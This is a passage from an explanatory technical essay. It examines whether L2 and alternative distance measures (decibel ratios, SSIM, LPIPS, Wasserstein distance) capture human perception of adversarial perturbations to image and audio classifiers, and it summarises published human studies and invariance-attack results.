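Suppose a faint hiss has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.001 and the recording has 16,000 samples per second. The hiss has an L2 size of 0.13 over one second and 0.25 over four, although it sounds equally loud. Researchers therefore often report the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

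signal-to-noise ratio = 20 log₁₀( ‖x‖ / ‖δ‖ )

If the speech has an amplitude of 0.1, the ratio is 40 dB for both lengths. If the speech is half as loud, the hiss is easier to hear and the ratio falls to 34 dB. For a single recording, a smaller L2 distance always gives a higher ratio, so the two measures rank perturbations in the same order.

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked a speech recogniser by minimising squared L2 distance while limiting the peak loudness of the perturbation relative to that of the recording. On average, the perturbation was 31 dB quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high as the recording's.

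Relative loudness still does not account for masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one at a similar pitch. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues used a model of human hearing to estimate how loud a perturbation could be at each frequency before a listener would notice it. Their attack could make the perturbation louder where the speech would hide it, even if this increased the L2 distance.

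### Which repairs work

| Data | Are the coordinates quantities? | Do they share a unit? | Are the points in between valid? | More usable measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric columns | Yes | Rarely | Not if rules link the columns | Standardised or cost-weighted distance over valid rows |
| Categories | No | No | No | Number of swaps, weighted by cost |
| Text | No | No | No | Number of edits that preserve the meaning |
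| Embeddings | Yes | Only within one layer of one model | Not as text | Distance relative to the spacing between tokens |
| Program features | Mostly no | No | No | Cost of edits that keep the program working |
| Audio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loudness relative to the recording, with masking |

Standardising and weighting solve only the problem of units. An attack on standardised columns can still return a fractional value for a category such as "nurse", or a loan whose values can't occur together, so a table with categories or linked columns also needs constraints. Constraints alone don't determine whether to measure an amount in dollars or thousands of dollars.

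An attack's results also depend on when it applies the constraints. Silva and colleagues converted HopSkipJump's results to valid rows only after the attack finished, which may be why its success rate fell by almost half. They propose enforcing validity at every step, much as DDN rounds pixel values in every iteration. This could find valid adversarial rows that conversion at the end misses, and so give a tighter upper bound on the minimum distance.

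## Does a small distance mean that the two images look alike?

L2 distance suits images better than most other kinds of data, but even for images it often doesn't match what people see. Two pictures can be far apart in L2 and look the same, or close in L2 and look different. "Look alike" can mean that people can't tell two pictures apart, or that they see a difference but still say both show a dog.

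### Far apart but alike

Suppose a black 28×28 image contains a white vertical bar, 20 pixels high and 3 pixels wide. Moving the bar one pixel to the right barely changes how the image looks, but it turns 20 pixels black and 20 white, so the L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3. That is about twice the smallest distance between MNIST digits of different classes (3.03).

A slight change in brightness can also exceed the usual budgets. Raising every value by 5/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.09 on a 32×32 colour image and 7.6 on a 224×224 one. The usual budgets for these sizes are 0.5 and 3.0.

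A small rotation can move an image far in L2 while barely changing how it looks. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, discuss two 32×32 photographs, of a dog and a horse, that other researchers had rotated and shifted slightly to fool a network. The altered photographs look much like the originals, but their L2 distance from them is at least 15.83. That is more than 30 times the usual budget, so an L2 test at the usual budget would not include them.

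### Close but different

The L2 size of a perturbation doesn't depend on where in the image the changes are. The table shows an L2 size of 3.0 spread evenly over smaller and smaller parts of a 224×224 colour image.

| Area changed | Values changed | Change per value, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 150,528 | 2.0 |
| 50×50 square | 7,500 | 8.8 |
| 10×10 square | 300 | 44 |
| Three pixels | 9 | 255 |

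A change of two levels to every pixel is very hard to see, but a 10×10 square 44 levels lighter than a plain background is a visible spot.

A concentrated change can also alter what a picture shows. Turning eight black pixels white in an MNIST digit has an L2 size of 2.8, and eight white pixels in a row could form the bar that makes a 1 into a 7. A change of the same L2 size spread evenly over all 784 pixels alters each pixel by only 0.1, and the digit is still a 1.

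Sharif and colleagues tested this difference on people. They took 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and made two altered versions of each, both at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from the original. Both versions were designed to fool an adversarially trained network, but one attack started from an image structurally similar to the original and the other from a structurally dissimilar one. They divided 99 participants into three groups and asked each person to label 25 images of one kind.

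| Images | Participants | Correct labels | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 25 | 93% | 4.31 |
| Altered, similar structure | 38 | 89% | 4.37 |
| Altered, dissimilar structure | 36 | 57% | 2.97 |

The drop from 93% to 89% could be due to chance, but the drop to 57% could not. So the same L2 distance left most photographs recognisable in one case and made many unrecognisable in the other. But that distance was 6, which is 12 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, so the experiment doesn't show that a perturbation of 0.5 can mislead anyone. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people at smaller distances.

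The effect was even larger when they measured distance by the number of changed pixels. A member of the team edited MNIST digits by hand, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average, and participants gave the edited digits their original label only 3% of the time. The 14.29% threshold from Papernot and colleagues' human study therefore applies only to changes like the ones Papernot's attack made.

### What people notice

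Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether people could see a perturbation. They showed online participants an ImageNet photograph and either an identical copy or an altered version, each for one second with a short blank screen in between, and asked whether the two were the same. Participants answered "different" 4.1% of the time when the images were identical, and 8%, 12% and 51% of the time for L2 attacks of size 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4.

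For this one kind of attack, a larger L2 distance made the change easier to see. L2 distance was a worse guide to what people noticed when Laidlaw and colleagues compared seven kinds of attack, including some that warp an image slightly or shift its colours. For each attack at each strength, they compared the average distance with the share of people who noticed a change. LPIPS, a measure that uses a neural network, had a correlation of 0.94 with that share. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS matched people's judgements better than L2 did.

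An L∞ limit doesn't guarantee that two images look alike either. In a small test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each saw 40 images from four attacks with the same L∞ limit. All the images were altered, but the researchers told participants that half were and asked them to pick out those 20. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others.

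### Perturbations that change what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) estimated that people can still recognise a 224×224 photograph after random changes with an L2 size of up to 30. They then tested whether a perturbation of that size could change what people see if it was designed to do so. They used several networks to design the perturbations and showed each resulting image for a fifth of a second. The 119 participants had to choose one of nine animal categories.

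Perturbations designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the network had been trained against L2 perturbations of up to 3.0, about 90% of participants' answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

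Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. A distance of 30 is less than a quarter of that, but ten times the usual budget. Participants began to choose the intended category more than 10% of the time when the perturbation had an L2 size of about 9. So human vision, too, has weak directions, in which a perturbation affects what people see far more than random noise of the same length.

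These results suggest that robust networks and people rely on some of the same patterns, but they can still place the boundaries between classes differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, while each of the four classifiers tested predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

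The average is about 50% by design, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches any answer. As a fairer measure, 17 other robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues did not use to make the pictures matched participants' answers 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The four classifiers used to make the pictures were trained against L∞ perturbations, so networks trained against L2 perturbations might match participants' answers more or less often.

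### Invariance attacks

An invariance attack changes what an image shows while the model's label stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial attack. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) showed that training a model to withstand larger perturbations can make it more vulnerable to invariance attacks.

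Adding the bar that turns the 1 into a 7 changes the image by an L2 distance of 2.8. Lowering the contrast of the 1 instead, by lightening every black pixel by 0.2 and darkening every white pixel by 0.2, changes it by 5.6, but the digit is still easy to read. A correct classifier has to change its label for the first perturbation and keep it for the second, even though the second is twice as large.

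| Minimum distance of the model for this 1 | With the bar added (2.8) | With lower contrast (5.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | May be right | May be right |
| 4 | Wrong: still labelled 1 | May be right |
| 6 | Wrong: still labelled 1 | Right |

A classifier that keeps the label 1 for every perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 5.6 will misclassify the 7. The minimum adversarial distance should therefore be no larger than the distance to the true class boundary. If it is larger, the model wrongly keeps its original label for some images whose true class has changed.

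Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry at a distance of 22. Random noise with the same L2 norm left both photographs looking almost unchanged. A model that kept the label "goldfinch" for every perturbation up to 20 would mislabel the pineapple.

Their main experiments used L0 and L∞ on MNIST. To turn one digit into another, a program searched the training set for the most similar digit of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. For the L0 attack, it then copied only the parts of the difference that seemed necessary. The researchers asked 40 people to label the results and counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The L0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing an average of about 26 pixels in those 55.

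When people gave a digit a new label after the L0 attack, an undefended network agreed with the new label 80% of the time. A network trained against L2 perturbations of up to 2 agreed only 27% of the time. This shows that the trained network was also insensitive to changes beyond those it was trained on. It does not show that the defence fails within its limit of 2, because many of these changes were probably larger than that in L2.

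Even a valid proof of robustness doesn't prevent the problem, because it assumes that no permitted change alters an image's correct label. One MNIST model was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. On 100 invariance examples within that limit, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 examples that one of the researchers drew by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

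*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains why making a model less sensitive to small changes need not make it respond to changes it wrongly ignores. A linear function, for example, can respond strongly to changes in one direction and hardly at all to changes in another, and limiting its strongest response does not increase its weakest.

A related attack makes an image hard to recognise without turning it into anything else. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 images until a separate recognition program, used as a stand-in for people, was right only about 49% of the time. The attacked model still classified every image correctly. A pilot study with five people supported the result, and adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success rate.

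### Do standard benchmarks contain mislabelled images?

If an attack changes what an image shows but the benchmark keeps the old label, a sensible answer counts as an error. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for such cases on CIFAR-10 at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74. Their best model kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, then labelled the 2,629 images the model got wrong.

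The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, most raters made the same mistake as the model. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set, so 100% may be the wrong target for models. The estimate relies on three raters from the research team, a small and possibly biased panel. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports that successful attacks within this budget "not infrequently" changed what people saw in the image, but gives no count.

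### SSIM

Researchers have proposed several replacements for L2 distance, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance that perfectly matches human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Their argument is that if a distance always placed two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes, anyone could label a new picture by comparing it with one known example of each class and choosing the closest.

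The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two images one small patch at a time. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, describes it as a comparison of luminance, contrast and structure that gives a score between −1 and 1, where 1 is the most similar. If a patch has mean brightness μ and standard deviation σ in one image, μ' and σ' in the other, and covariance c between the two, then

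SSIM = 2μμ' / (μ² + μ'²) × 2c / (σ² + σ'²)

apart from two small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over its patches.

SSIM is much more tolerant of brightness changes than L2 is. Suppose a patch has a mean of 0.5 and every value rises by 0.05. SSIM's brightness factor is then 0.995 and its contrast and structure factor is 1, so the patches count as almost identical. On a 32×32 colour image, the same change has an L2 size of 2.8.

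SSIM still compares patches at the same position, so it handles movement badly. The slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36 against the original in the paper by Sharif and colleagues. They also found two pictures of different animals that scored 0.89 against each other, higher than the 0.77 that one of them scored against a noisy copy of itself.

### LPIPS

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, compares how a neural network responds to two images. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it as follows:

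1. Run each image through an image-recognition network and record the outputs of its internal layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of outputs to an L2 length of 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the values into one list per image and take the L2 distance between the two lists.

LPIPS is also an L2 distance, but between network features instead of pixels. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced LPIPS and found that such features matched human judgements of similarity far better than SSIM did. The original version also weights each feature to fit those judgements.

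Training against perturbations with a limited LPIPS distance can protect a model from several kinds of attack. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks: L2, L∞, warping, recolouring and changes to JPEG compression. A model trained this way correctly classified 32.5% of images under all five attacks, compared with 12.3% for a model trained against L2 attacks. The LPIPS-trained model was slightly less accurate under the L2 attack alone, at 37.7% compared with 41.0%.

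One drawback is that the distance depends on the network used to compute it. AlexNet tends to give distances about twice as large as ResNet-50 does, so a limit of 0.5 is hard to interpret unless the researcher names the network.

LPIPS attacks are also harder to run than L2 attacks. An L2 attack can shorten a perturbation that is too long, but an LPIPS attack has to search for a nearby image within the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two search methods with the same attack, limit and model, and the model's accuracy was 45.2% with one method and 28.7% with the other.

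The network that computes LPIPS can have adversarial examples of its own, as *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) points out. An attacker could exploit them to find an image that looks different from the original but has a small LPIPS distance. The same paper describes two defenses, R-LPIPS, which adds adversarial training, and LipSim, which uses a network with a limited Lipschitz constant to make it possible to prove a limit on how much the distance can change.

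A lower distance under a learned measure such as LPIPS also doesn't prove that people will notice the change less. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) capped the change to any one value at 4/255 while keeping the total absolute change about the same. The attack's success rate on ImageNet fell only from 89.43% to 85.51%, and its images moved closer to the originals under LPIPS and other learned measures. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't directly show that people would find the changes harder to detect.

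### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. Each image is first scaled so that its values add up to 1. Moving an amount of brightness m over r pixels contributes m × r to a total, and the distance is the smallest total that turns one image into the other. The table uses the white bar from the start of this section as an example.

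| Bar moved by | L2 distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 6.3 | 1 |
| 2 pixels | 8.9 | 2 |
| 3 pixels | 11.0 | 3 |
| 10 pixels | 11.0 | 10 |

Once a bar in an image has moved far enough that its old and new positions no longer overlap, moving it farther doesn't change the L2 distance, but the Wasserstein distance keeps rising in proportion to the movement. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found that the Wasserstein distance also grew roughly in proportion to the size of a set of common image changes, while the L2 distance did not.

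The scaling step removes differences in overall brightness. Halving every value in an image makes it much darker, but the scaled image is unchanged, so the Wasserstein distance between the original and the darker image is zero. A test that uses this distance needs a separate limit on how much the overall brightness can change.

Wasserstein distance also takes a lot of computation to use in an attack. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) brings a perturbed image back within the budget by repeatedly adjusting an approximate plan for moving the brightness. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that the resulting images used much less than the allowed budget, which made the attack considerably weaker. Early results with this method may therefore overstate how robust models were.

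Attacks with no distance limit don't reliably keep their changes invisible either. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six attacks that have no Lp limit on pixel changes. Three alter colours and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. In ratings from 346 people, none of the six reliably produced images that looked as unmodified as real photographs.

### L2 distance as a minimum requirement

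Despite these failures, L2 distance can still be used as a test. A small enough L2 perturbation leaves a picture looking the same, so a model that recognises what people recognise should give it the same label. On this view, small L2 perturbations are a sample of the changes a model should withstand, chosen because they are easy to define and search. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) accept that small amounts of added noise are invisible, but object that many other invisible changes, such as slight rotations, have a large L2 distance.

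How well this argument works depends on the size of the perturbation. The table converts the human results to a root-mean-square change per value.

| Source | Image size | L2 distance | Grey levels per value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 224×224 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 8% of answers were "different" |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 224×224 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 12% were "different" |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 224×224 | 9.4 | 6.2 | 51% were "different" |
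| Tramèr and colleagues | 224×224 | 19 | 12.5 | A goldfinch became a pineapple |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 224×224 | 30 | 19.7 | About 90% of answers no longer matched the original |
| Sharif and colleagues | 32×32 | 6 | 27.6 | 57% to 89% of labels were correct |

The usual L2 budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both allow a change of about two grey levels per value, which people rarely noticed. An L2 robustness test is most convincing when a model fails it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified every image at an L2 budget of 4.7, although people noticed changes of that size only 12% of the time. The L2 attack was also the most effective of the five simple attacks at a given level of visibility.

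Experiments by Gaziv and colleagues suggest that training a network against L2 perturbations can make its errors more like human ones. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) adds evidence from images that differ greatly but produce the same response inside a network. People recognised such images more easily if they came from a network trained against L2 perturbations than if they came from an ordinary one.

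Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a network that resists L2 attacks can still be vulnerable to other small changes. The network that kept 41.0% accuracy under L2 attacks kept only 22.8% when the attacker warped the images slightly. The usual L2 budgets are also large enough to change what some pictures show. For example, an L2 perturbation of 3.0 can completely erase a distant bird that covers 10×10 pixels and differs from the sky by 44 grey levels.

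The argument covers only small perturbations, so it is weakest for attacks with no distance limit. On MNIST, the average distance to the hardest target class in Carlini and Wagner's experiments was 6.03, enough to switch 36 pixels between black and white. The invariance examples that people read as a different digit differed from the originals in about 26 pixels on average, which is an L2 distance of at most about 5.1. A defence that raised every MNIST distance well above 5.1 would have to ignore some of the strokes that distinguish one digit from another.
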